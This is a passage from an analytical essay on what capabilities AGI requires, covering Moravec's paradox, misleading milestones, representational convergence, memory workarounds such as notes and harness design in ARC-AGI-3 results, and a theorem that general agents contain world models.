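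Machines passed the challenge without having common sense, but their success may have been a useful indicator in 2019 that the method behind it was worth watching. That method, training a large network on enormous amounts of text, became the basis of today's general-purpose models, whereas Deep Blue's method did not lead to anything comparable.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that engineers could get a computer to play draughts like an adult fairly easily, but could hardly give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) expresses this as a difference in computation, with sensorimotor tasks needing more than cognitive ones. The usual explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless, while abstract reasoning is much more recent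 and feels difficult even when it needs little computation.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) applies the paradox to American jobs and divides it into four parts:

- how much people differ in their performance of a task;
- how much data about the task is available;
- how much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people can't easily put it into words;
- how much more efficiently people learn the task than machines do.

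In the index, small differences between people in an ability count as a sign that evolution has had time to perfect it, and therefore that it will be hard to reproduce in machines. Factor analysis misses abilities that everyone shares equally, so a list of required abilities based on human test scores may omit the ones that take engineers longest to reproduce.

The paradox correctly predicts only some of the order in which machines master tasks. Image classifiers were making fewer errors than a human on a standard photo test by 2015, about a decade before machines did serious research mathematics. If evolution's head start were decisive, object recognition should have been among the last abilities machines acquired. The amount of data explains this order better, because the web is full of labelled photographs but has no comparable record of what hands feel as they work. The two explanations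 also lead to different forecasts for robots. If the obstacle is missing data, a company could remove it within a few years by collecting enough.

The paradox also does not rank desk jobs by how hard they are to automate. Proving a theorem and updating a customer's record are both cognitive tasks that no animal evolved to do. Even a reliable prediction of the order in which machines will master tasks would not show which ones AGI requires, because the last task mastered could be optional. In Bara's economic model, some physical tasks can require infinite computation, in which case workers keep a share of national income even after AGI arrives. The model assumes this possibility and does not provide evidence that machines will never do those tasks.

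### Two faults in milestones

In 2023 Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up created the word processor that became Google Docs, described two ways a milestone can mislead.

A proxy task may track an ability in people but not in machines. A bar exam is a reasonable test for future lawyers, and it doesn't need to check whether they can remember a client's case from one week to the next, because nearly everyone who passes can. GPT-4 passed the exam after training on a vast amount of text, but Newman pointed out that it lacked lasting memory, reliable extended reasoning and consistent adherence to known facts, all of which legal practice requires. Proxies tend to be self-contained so that they are easy to mark, which also makes them easier for machines than the work they represent.

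The second fault is the degenerate solution, which satisfies the wording of a milestone but not its purpose. Taken literally, the milestone "first book written by a computer" was met in 1984, when a program called Racter produced *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, 120 pages of stories, poems and imagined conversations. Newman thought it would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it. Similarly, an AI could "contribute to open-source software" by correcting spelling mistakes in the documentation.

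Counting milestones doesn't solve the problem. Newman imagines a robot that masters skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming in quick succession and seems close to mastering every Olympic sport. But if it has never played a team sport or wrestled an opponent, those four successes are weak evidence that it can master the rest.

His remedy was to use real work with economic value. Forecasters had been too pessimistic about many artificial tests but too optimistic about self-driving cars, and he did not think this was a coincidence. He also saw that once AI can do the easy jobs on a freelance marketplace, those jobs disappear, so the remaining ones are harder and the same success rate means something different. The remedy has a further limit, because translation was real, paid work, and programs that could do nothing else still took over much of it.

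Research mathematics is a more recent test of these ideas. Newman suggested new theorems as a milestone that would particularly indicate creativity and insight, unless they came from a special-purpose system. By September 2026 OpenAI's models had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems, while Astra still failed most of AutomationBench's office workflows. AI may also be completing the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet in an equally unexpected order. OpenAI says Astra has formalised one important proof, which is a start on one of the hardest tasks, but nobody has published a comparable result for following a new film, one of the easiest.

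Part of the explanation is probably that proofs are easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Office workflows depend on unwritten conventions, and mistakes may go unnoticed for weeks. If this is right, machines will tend to master tasks early when the results are easy to check reliably, even if people find those tasks hard.

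### Do different routes converge?

Machines succeeded at chess, translation and the Winograd schemas one task at a time, and narrow tasks allow shortcuts. A general system will face tasks that nobody has anticipated, so its developers can't prepare a shortcut for each one. Having to handle such a wide range of tasks might therefore lead machines to solve problems more as humans do, even though chess did not. One way to test this is to examine how the machines work internally.

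Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks are coming to represent the world in the same way. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which one can think of as a point in space. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers show photographs to the first and give the matching captions to the second. For each item i, they find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and measure how many are the same:

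alignment = average over all items of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The two models are perfectly aligned on spaniels if both place a picture or description of a spaniel closest to the same ten items. Huh and colleagues found that alignment rose as models became larger and more capable. They hypothesise that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms. One cause they propose is the range of tasks a model must handle, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

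Their theory also specifies what the shared model would contain. The similarity of two events a and b would reflect how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) )

Suppose that dogs appear in 1% of scenes, leashes in 2%, and both together in 0.2%. If they appeared independently, they would occur together in 0.02% of scenes, so the actual rate is ten times what we would expect by chance. This association would appear in both photographs and written descriptions, so models trained on either could end up with a similar map.

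Alignment between vision and language models is limited so far, with a highest score of about 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and a thousand items, so the models' representations have something in common, but most of their nearest neighbours differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between a model's performance and its alignment appears only with this nearest-neighbour measure. A general convergence should appear in other measures too.

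*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), drawing on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that the apparent alignment between models partly reflects a growing number of possible chance correlations. A fair comparison would therefore measure each pair of models against the score the same pair gets with shuffled captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also raises the philosophers' "disjunction problem". If dogs and leashes nearly always appear together, correlations alone can't show whether an internal state represents dogs, leashes or either one, so two models could match closely without representing the same thing.

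*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations are aligned but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It objects that representations can't converge to the probability distribution of events in the world, because that distribution is not a representation. This seems to be a problem with the wording more than the measurements, since one could say that the models are converging on accurate knowledge of the distribution. The paper replies that Huh and colleagues do not explain what that knowledge consists of.

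Comparing models with people matters more for deciding what AGI requires than comparing models with each other. Two models may agree because both learned from photographs and sentences that people made. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the same ideal representation, the factors that push models towards it should also make them resemble brain activity more closely. But even a perfect match would concern only how a system represents things, and a model could represent the world as people do and still forget yesterday's conversation.

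### A workspace inside a language model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues studied something closer to the way people reason. According to global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. Guided by this theory, the researchers looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models.

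They began by looking for internal activity that a model could readily put into words. At each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in the activity would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. Averaging over positions and a thousand prompts gave one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and position t. Applying the matrix and then the model's usual output step to this activity produces a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to use. The averaging filters out effects specific to one context. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

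Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for all combinations of a few such word directions. They found that it had four other properties that the theory associates with conscious access. The model could hold a concept there when told to, use it in silent reasoning and apply it to different questions, while most of the model's processing took place elsewhere. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active, the model can retrieve its capital, currency or continent. The researchers had selected the directions only for being easy to put into words, so their method did not build in the other properties.

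With its J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Removing a component in this way can reveal what a task requires, and the result suggests that these models need some sort of workspace for complex reasoning. The workspace is therefore at most a requirement of the particular route these models take.

The resemblance to the brain is also partial. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim to have found the full architecture that the theory describes. A language model has no clearly separate processors competing for access, and the broadcasting they observed happens in a single pass through the network, whereas the brain's workspace relies on circulating signals. Their method also gives an incomplete picture of Claude, because it can detect only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

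Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, commented on the study in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. The report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably improved the work, but independent laboratories have not yet shown how far the result extends to other companies' models.

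Convergence between language models and humans also calls for caution because the models learned from text in which people reported and explained their thoughts, whereas octopus minds evolved separately from ours. A model might acquire a workspace by imitating human writing that reflects one, rather than because every general reasoner must have one. Finding a workspace in a capable system that had never learned from human language would be much stronger evidence that general reasoning requires one.

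## When a workaround counts as having the capability

Machines learned to play chess, translate and resolve pronouns without the abilities people use for those tasks. A critic can accept these successes and still call them workarounds, meaning that the machine used another capability or an outside tool to make up for one it lacked. If the critic is right, the machine still lacks that capability, which could later delay AGI. But some workarounds may be so effective that the system has the capability.

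### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a particular occasion. A tired person can lose the thread of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain that the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 for respecting this distinction when comparing people with machines. They give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question.

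Performance can also exceed competence, as when a student cheats on an exam. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define a machine's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a machine "knows" anything. They observe that researchers often doubt a language model's good results but seldom its bad ones, and they name two biases that can make a machine look less capable than it is.

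Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of taking a failed test as proof of a missing competence when something else caused the failure. In 2022, Lakretz and others reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, such as "The dogs that the cat near the trees watches are barking", where "are" has to agree with "dogs". But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced.

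Mechanistic chauvinism means dismissing a machine's competence because it works differently from people's. Millière and Rathkopf instead consider how general and flexible the machine's method is. They would say that a network can add even if it uses a general method that people don't, provided the method works on numbers the network has never seen. They would not say so of a program that had memorised a huge table of sums, because it couldn't handle a sum outside the table.

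Millière and Rathkopf accept human cognition as a place to start looking. One could object that it is also the right yardstick, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and the models learned from human text. But if the definition of a competence includes its physical basis in the brain, then logically no computer can have it, and experiments become pointless.

The opposite error is to read human abilities into a machine's output. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call one version of this the "ascription fallacy". Their main example is Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues gave other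 language models only a retrieved description of one of the experiments, without training them on it. These models matched human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. So a close match to human choices does not show that a model reaches them the way people do.

Forecasters can fully accept that criticism and still credit a machine with what it does. They would commit the fallacy if they used a human test as a proxy, assuming that a model that passes it also has the other abilities that people who pass it usually have.

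Tools make both kinds of error easier to make. Language models do well on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Webb and others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run a short program. If they are right, the program only does the counting, and the model still has to find the analogy, which is the ability being tested. If a tool solved the whole puzzle, we would learn nothing about the model, although the model and the tool together could solve it.

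### The case against notes and long inputs

Whether a workaround counts as having the capability matters most for long-term memory. A language model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so developers rely on its context window (the text it can take in at once) and on software that saves notes and retrieves them later. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 a score of zero for memory storage in their tests, call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that mistaking them for real breadth leads to bad forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

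Besides arguing that long inputs fail once work lasts for weeks, they object that filling the context window is inefficient, expensive and liable to overload the model's attention. They also think search hides two separate weaknesses. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experiences that it can update. Looking up facts in a database helps with the first, but they deny that it can replace an integrated memory of past dealings with a person or a project.

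The expense is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent takes in d tokens (words or pieces of words) each working day and rereads its whole history every morning, including the latest day's additions. After n days it has read:

total = d × n(n + 1) / 2

An agent that adds 30,000 tokens a day to its history will have 15 million after 500 days. If it rereads the whole history once a day, it will have read about 3.8 billion tokens by then. Developers can avoid much of this rereading by storing the model's intermediate calculations. In the standard design, however, the model still compares each new token with everything before it, so each one takes more computation as the history grows.

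Hendrycks and colleagues allow for memory that works differently from a human's. They suggest that a suitable system might include a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the fixed ones. But their tests measure only what the system can do, such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the ending of yesterday's novel draft, or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. An agent with good notes could do all of these. Graders must therefore either forbid notes, which amounts to requiring a particular mechanism, or accept that a workaround can earn full marks for memory.

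The best-known argument that notes will not be enough comes from Dwarkesh Patel. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his production work and had found it hard to get humanlike labour out of them. He compared the problem to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions about it, a method by which no student would learn to play. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that this was a major obstacle.

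The saxophone is a good example because nobody can fully write down the skill of playing it. Much office work instead depends on facts that a new employee could learn from a page of notes, such as which client dislikes phone calls and where the old contracts are. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for tacit skills, and its relevance to AGI depends on how much of a general system's work requires them.

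### The case for learning without changing the weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning* supposes that no breakthrough comes and developers still can't train a day's experience into a model. It argues that long contexts, high-quality summaries and detailed documentation could together work much like learning on the job. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also suggested that learning within the context might be enough. Context windows were growing about thirtyfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*. At that rate, a one-million-token window would reach the 15 million tokens in the example above in about ten months. Epoch AI adds that very long inputs will need better hardware and algorithms to avoid being too slow or expensive.

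A machine also has an advantage over Patel's saxophone students. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* points out that a user only has to work out once how to make an AI do something. The user can then give the same instructions to a thousand copies, whereas every new employee has to learn the job separately.

Developers can also retrain a model from time to time on what its users and agents have recorded, so its lasting knowledge grows in steps. The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model learned before. One well-known remedy is DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, which IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes as slowing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The method minimises:

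L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. The constant λ sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. If one weight is a hundred times as important as another, moving it by the same amount adds a hundred times the penalty. A heavily protected network has less freedom to learn anything new.

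More recent methods reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. In Google's Nested Learning, different parts of a network change at different speeds, so that fast parts handle the immediate context while deep layers stay mostly fixed. Gabe Goodhart of IBM told the company's magazine that the published results do not solve the problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, finds that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs (on-policy training) than when they train on text from elsewhere, which pulls them further from their previous behaviour. Stephanie Chan's talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* presents tests of the idea that a model can update its weights more selectively if it can tell from its context what kind of task it faces.

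Even if these methods succeed, developers may have commercial and safety reasons to keep the weights fixed. Goodhart notes that customers trust a system partly because it behaves the same from day to day, and a model that learned continuously might behave differently for each user. Chan adds that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that doesn't change. Developers could therefore store the first AGI's experiences outside its weights even after they learn how to put them inside.

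### What agents with notes can and cannot retain

Several papers from 2026 address whether stored notes amount to learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) accepts that developers use external stores because they cannot yet update a model's weights reliably, but argues that this substitute should not be evaluated "as though it were the learning mechanism itself". It cites Voyager, a *Minecraft* agent that saves its skills as programs but relies on the same frozen model it started with to combine them in new ways.

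That is a limitation if the frozen model combines skills badly, but a capable model may combine them well enough. The paper itself puts records of particular events in an external store, and durable rules that should apply in any context in the weights, an adapter or some other learned component. It allows skills to be in either place.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives an example of external learning. Its agent, Eko, explores an environment without being given tasks, demonstrations or rewards, and writes down the techniques it discovers. Deleting a technique from the notes removes the corresponding skill. This shows where Eko keeps the skill. It isn't evidence that Eko never learned it, because removing the right brain tissue can also remove a skill that a person has learned. Readable notes also let people see and correct what an agent has learned, which they can't easily do with weights.

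The paper also describes two problems. A false belief can become entrenched once it is in the notes, because the agent will read it again and act on it. The notes also keep growing unless something limits them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes how, in large unmanaged stores, searches return irrelevant material, errors accumulate, and lessons from old tasks do harm when the tasks change. It nevertheless argues that continual learning does not strictly require continuous changes to the weights. In its framework, an agent updates what it has stored as it works, and a slower process improves its policy for deciding what to store and retrieve.

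To find out whether an agent benefits from its memory, the paper compares it with an identical agent whose memory has been wiped:

ΔP_t = (performance at time t with memory) − (performance at time t after a reset)

If an agent completes 70% of its tasks in week ten with its notes and 55% without them, its memory adds 15 percentage points to its completion rate. Measuring this difference is more informative than testing whether the agent can repeat yesterday's conversation. A good model may need no memory for easy tasks, and a negative difference would mean the notes made its performance worse.

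The paper also separates four stages at which memory can fail: preserving the information, finding it, using it, and doing better as a result. If each stage worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of useful experiences would help. Hendrycks and colleagues' recall questions test the first two stages much more directly than the last two.

*Position* (2026) takes a middle view, proposing a core model that learns both from context and in its weights, with a working memory for what is currently relevant and a long-term memory for accumulated knowledge. This may well be the best engineering choice, since notes suit recent facts and weights suit skills that are hard to describe. But even if the combination works better than either kind of learning alone, that doesn't mean both are required.

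### Henry Molaison and J.C.

Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient known in research as H.M., remained intelligent but could no longer live independently. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares language models to people with his kind of amnesia because the models lose what they learn in a conversation when it ends. In 1955, two years after his operation, Molaison scored 112 on an IQ test with an average score of 100. He still had his vocabulary and most of what he had learned as a young man, and he could repeat a short list of digits. But he could meet someone, talk with them for a while, and fail to recognise them minutes later.

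Molaison's case supports Hendrycks and colleagues' warning that a high total score can hide severe amnesia. He could read and write, but written reminders did not give him back an independent life. Notes could be a better workaround for an agent, because a person with severe amnesia has to remember that the notes exist and realise when to look at them, while an agent's harness can load them automatically at the start of every session. The agent can also read hundreds of pages in seconds.

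The neuropsychologist Barbara Wilson described another patient, known as J.C., who did much better. He was a young man studying law when a brain haemorrhage left him with severe amnesia. Over several years, and with his family's help, he built a system of diaries, notes, recordings and alarms. He went on to live alone and support himself by repairing furniture. His biological memory had not recovered, but the system replaced it for the purposes of running his life.

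J.C. resembles a famous example in philosophy, published in 1998, in which Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind, provided he always has it with him and trusts it. Even someone who rejects that claim about minds can accept that the man can find his way to a museum with his notebook.

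Both patients differ from a language model with frozen weights because they could still learn some things through repetition. Molaison got better over three days at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having practised. An agent with frozen weights and good notes can record that it practised yesterday and what happened, but it will improve only if the lesson fits into words, code or examples. J.C. could also acquire habits through repetition, which probably helped him use his system. His success therefore shows that notes can replace the memory of facts and events, but not that they can replace practice.

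### Astra with and without its own history

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more recent test of what a memory arrangement can do. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long. The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

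| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

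With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort on the standard harness. The bottom row shows that the adapter added more than 60 points at an effort of "none", where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that Business Standard's explanation, that the only change was how much of its own thinking Astra could retain, is too simple. Much of the benefit may come from a better record of what had happened in the game, though Astra could also have been reasoning in its visible replies.

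OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI sells the model and so had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

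Better context management explains only part of Astra's 99.9%. It raised Sol's score from 7.8% on the standard harness to 38.3%, so the model must have improved a great deal too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses and credits the model with the whole difference.

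By Millière and Rathkopf's reasoning, the standard harness may keep a model from showing a competence it has. A person playing one of these games remembers what she was trying to do a moment ago. Depriving a model of that memory is like having a different person make each move, with only the previous player's notes to go on. Intelligent people might do badly under those conditions, and the result would be weak evidence of how well any of them could learn the game alone.

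The standard harness puts every company's model behind the same minimal interface, which is a good reason for ARC Prize to keep it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a separate claim about what AGI requires, and it is doubtful. A general system might, like a person, keep its plans in an internal state, which the standard harness would throw away. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score well below 100% can still be within the human range.

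The two harnesses give Astra different kinds of external memory and leave its weights unchanged, so comparing them can't show whether an agent ever needs to learn in its weights. The result does show that a score describes a model together with its way of keeping history, since Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

Which of these systems to judge depends on the claim. Someone comparing models from different companies should use the same harness for all of them, as ARC Prize does, but to decide whether AGI exists, they should judge the complete system that people can run, including its notes and tools. The Next Web objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while only the model is on sale. But it reports that the adapter uses documented features open to any developer, so a customer could assemble the same system.

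Judging the complete system would let a developer build a different harness for each task and claim the combined results. The harness should therefore stay the same across tasks, and people should not do part of the work. The system may still build its own tools. In a setup called PRO-LONG, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs to handle combat and moving guards. An engineer who wrote those programs in advance would have done part of Astra's job. Since Astra wrote them after encountering the game, they are evidence that it can adapt, although ARC Prize rightly cautions that the human testers had no such tools.

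### Four tests of a substitute

A system that uses a workaround should count as having a capability if the workaround does what the capability is needed for across the tasks in question. Whether it does depends on how wide a range of tasks it handles, how reliable it is on new tasks, how much it costs, and whether it still works as tasks get longer.

Notes and retrieval help with many kinds of work because so much of what workers learn can be put into words or code. They help least with skills that improve only through practice, and those skills are the best remaining argument for changing the weights. The adapter is also widely useful. OpenAI uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex, and did not build them for puzzle games. According to The Next Web, a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. If the harness would help just as much with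 office work, it adds a general capability, but if it depends on features of these games, it is closer to a shortcut.

ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence of reliability on new tasks because the games were unfamiliar and the company being tested did not run the test. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks. For this reason, Marcus called the robustness of Astra's ability the key question. Notes can mislead an agent on new tasks, because a lesson learned with one client may be wrong for the next. An agent that can detect when a note no longer applies has something much closer to memory than one that only retrieves the most similar text.

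**Cost.** The adapter was cheaper than the standard harness at every level of effort, and about a third cheaper at maximum effort, so Hendrycks and colleagues' complaint about inefficiency does not apply to it. Both were expensive compared with people. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 spent on the 99.9% score would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. A high price matters if AGI is defined by economic value, but it doesn't mean that the system lacks the capability. For memory, the key measure is how fast the cost rises as the history grows. Good summaries can slow the increase, but they may omit something that later matters.

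**Length.** Small failures of memory add up over a long project. If a system has probability r of recalling what it needs at each step, and one failure ruins the work, its chance of finishing n steps is:

P(success) = rⁿ

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ends the task, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and almost no chance of finishing 1,000. At 99.9%, the chances are 90% and 37%. These figures are too pessimistic for real agents, which can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but they show why a workaround can look perfect in a short test and fail over a month.

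The evidence that models can handle long tasks is encouraging but incomplete. GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a game that takes most people more than a day of play, using a harness that showed it only the screen. The Next Web reports that Astra scored around 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's test of long-horizon knowledge work, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 61% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra had got worse at reasoning over long contexts, so doing longer projects well does not seem to depend only on handling longer inputs. None of this evidence covers a job that lasts months, where colleagues and instructions change and a person would be expected to keep improving.

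On these tests, the adapter is a genuine substitute for the continuity of thought a person has within a game. Notes and retrieval can substitute for remembering facts and events over shorter projects, but nobody has shown that they can replace what a worker learns over a year. A fair trial would give an agent and a new employee the same job for several months and measure ΔP_t throughout. If the agent's memory kept improving its performance about as fast as the employee improved, there would be little reason to require weight updates for that kind of work. If the benefit levelled off after a few weeks while the employee kept improving, the critics would have evidence that the workaround leaves a gap in the agent's capability.

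## Requirements argued from the task itself: world models, bodies and scarce data

Some requirements follow from the task itself. For example, no person or machine can be sure of finding the largest of a thousand shuffled numbers without looking at all of them, because any number left out might be the largest. We can establish this without studying the human mind. To show that X is strictly required for AGI, a similar argument would have to show that no system could do the tasks in the definition without X.

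Few arguments about AGI come close to this standard, because meeting it requires an exact description of both the tasks and X. The best developed is a theorem about world models in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025).

### The world-model theorem

Researchers use "world model" for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists systems that predict how an environment will change, video generators and learned simulators, and adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Richens and colleagues use the term narrowly. For each state s, action a and possible next state s′, the environment has a transition probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model is any set of estimates P̂ whose errors stay within some limit ε:

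|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. On his view, intelligent behaviour can come from a constant loop of sensing and acting, without any explicit representation of the world. The theorem concerns whether such an agent could succeed at a wide range of goals that take several steps. It rests on assumptions about three things:

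- **The environment.** It has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The probabilities never change and depend only on the current state and action, and the agent always sees the whole state.
- **The goals.** A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and an "or" can join alternative sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.
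- **The agent.** It always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

This last condition is the regret bound. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to work out a world model whose errors satisfy, for n greater than 1:

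|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The limit shrinks as the agent succeeds more often or handles deeper goals, so depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.99 guarantees the same accuracy as a perfect one if it can handle goals about a hundred times as deep.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose a lamp has a red button and a green button. When the lamp is off, red turns it on 70% of the time and green does nothing. When it is on, either button turns it off. An outsider can discover the 70% figure by giving the agent a series of goals and watching which button it presses first.

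The lamp starts on, and each goal offers two ways to succeed. The agent can press red and then, in its next ten attempts to turn the lamp on with the red button, succeed at most k times. Alternatively, it can press green and then succeed more than k times. Both buttons turn the lamp off at the start, so the opening press only commits the agent to one of the two bets. The chances of winning each bet come from the binomial distribution:

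| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best opening press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Green |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Green |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Red |

An optimal agent switches from green to red when k reaches 7. Dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with δ = 0.5 may take the worse bet if its chance of winning is at least half that of the better one, which is true when k is 6 or 7. It could therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8.

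The exact match is partly luck, since a button that worked 73% of the time would produce the same switch. More attempts give a finer estimate. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the opening press adds one, so ten attempts make a goal of depth 21. For an optimal agent, the theorem limits the error to about 0.14 with ten attempts and about 0.014 with a thousand. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome, the outsider can recover the whole world model without looking inside the agent.

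Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gets the same information from much simpler goals. In the lamp example, the two bets together cover all 1,024 possible sequences of ten successes and failures. His method would offer the agent a choice between just two sequences, such as several successes in a row or a single failure. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, four have 0.240, and one failure has 0.3. An optimal agent therefore prefers three successes to a failure, but a failure to four successes. If p is the unknown probability of success, these choices show that p³ is at least 1 − p and p⁴ is at most 1 − p, so p must be between about 0.68 and 0.72.

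### How much the theorem demands of a general system

One could object that these goals are bets on probabilities, so an agent that wins them obviously has good estimates. There is something to this. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate how much an agent's choices reveal if it only maximises one fixed reward. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, an optimal agent's policy carries exactly this much information about the environment:

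number of states × log₂(number of actions) bits

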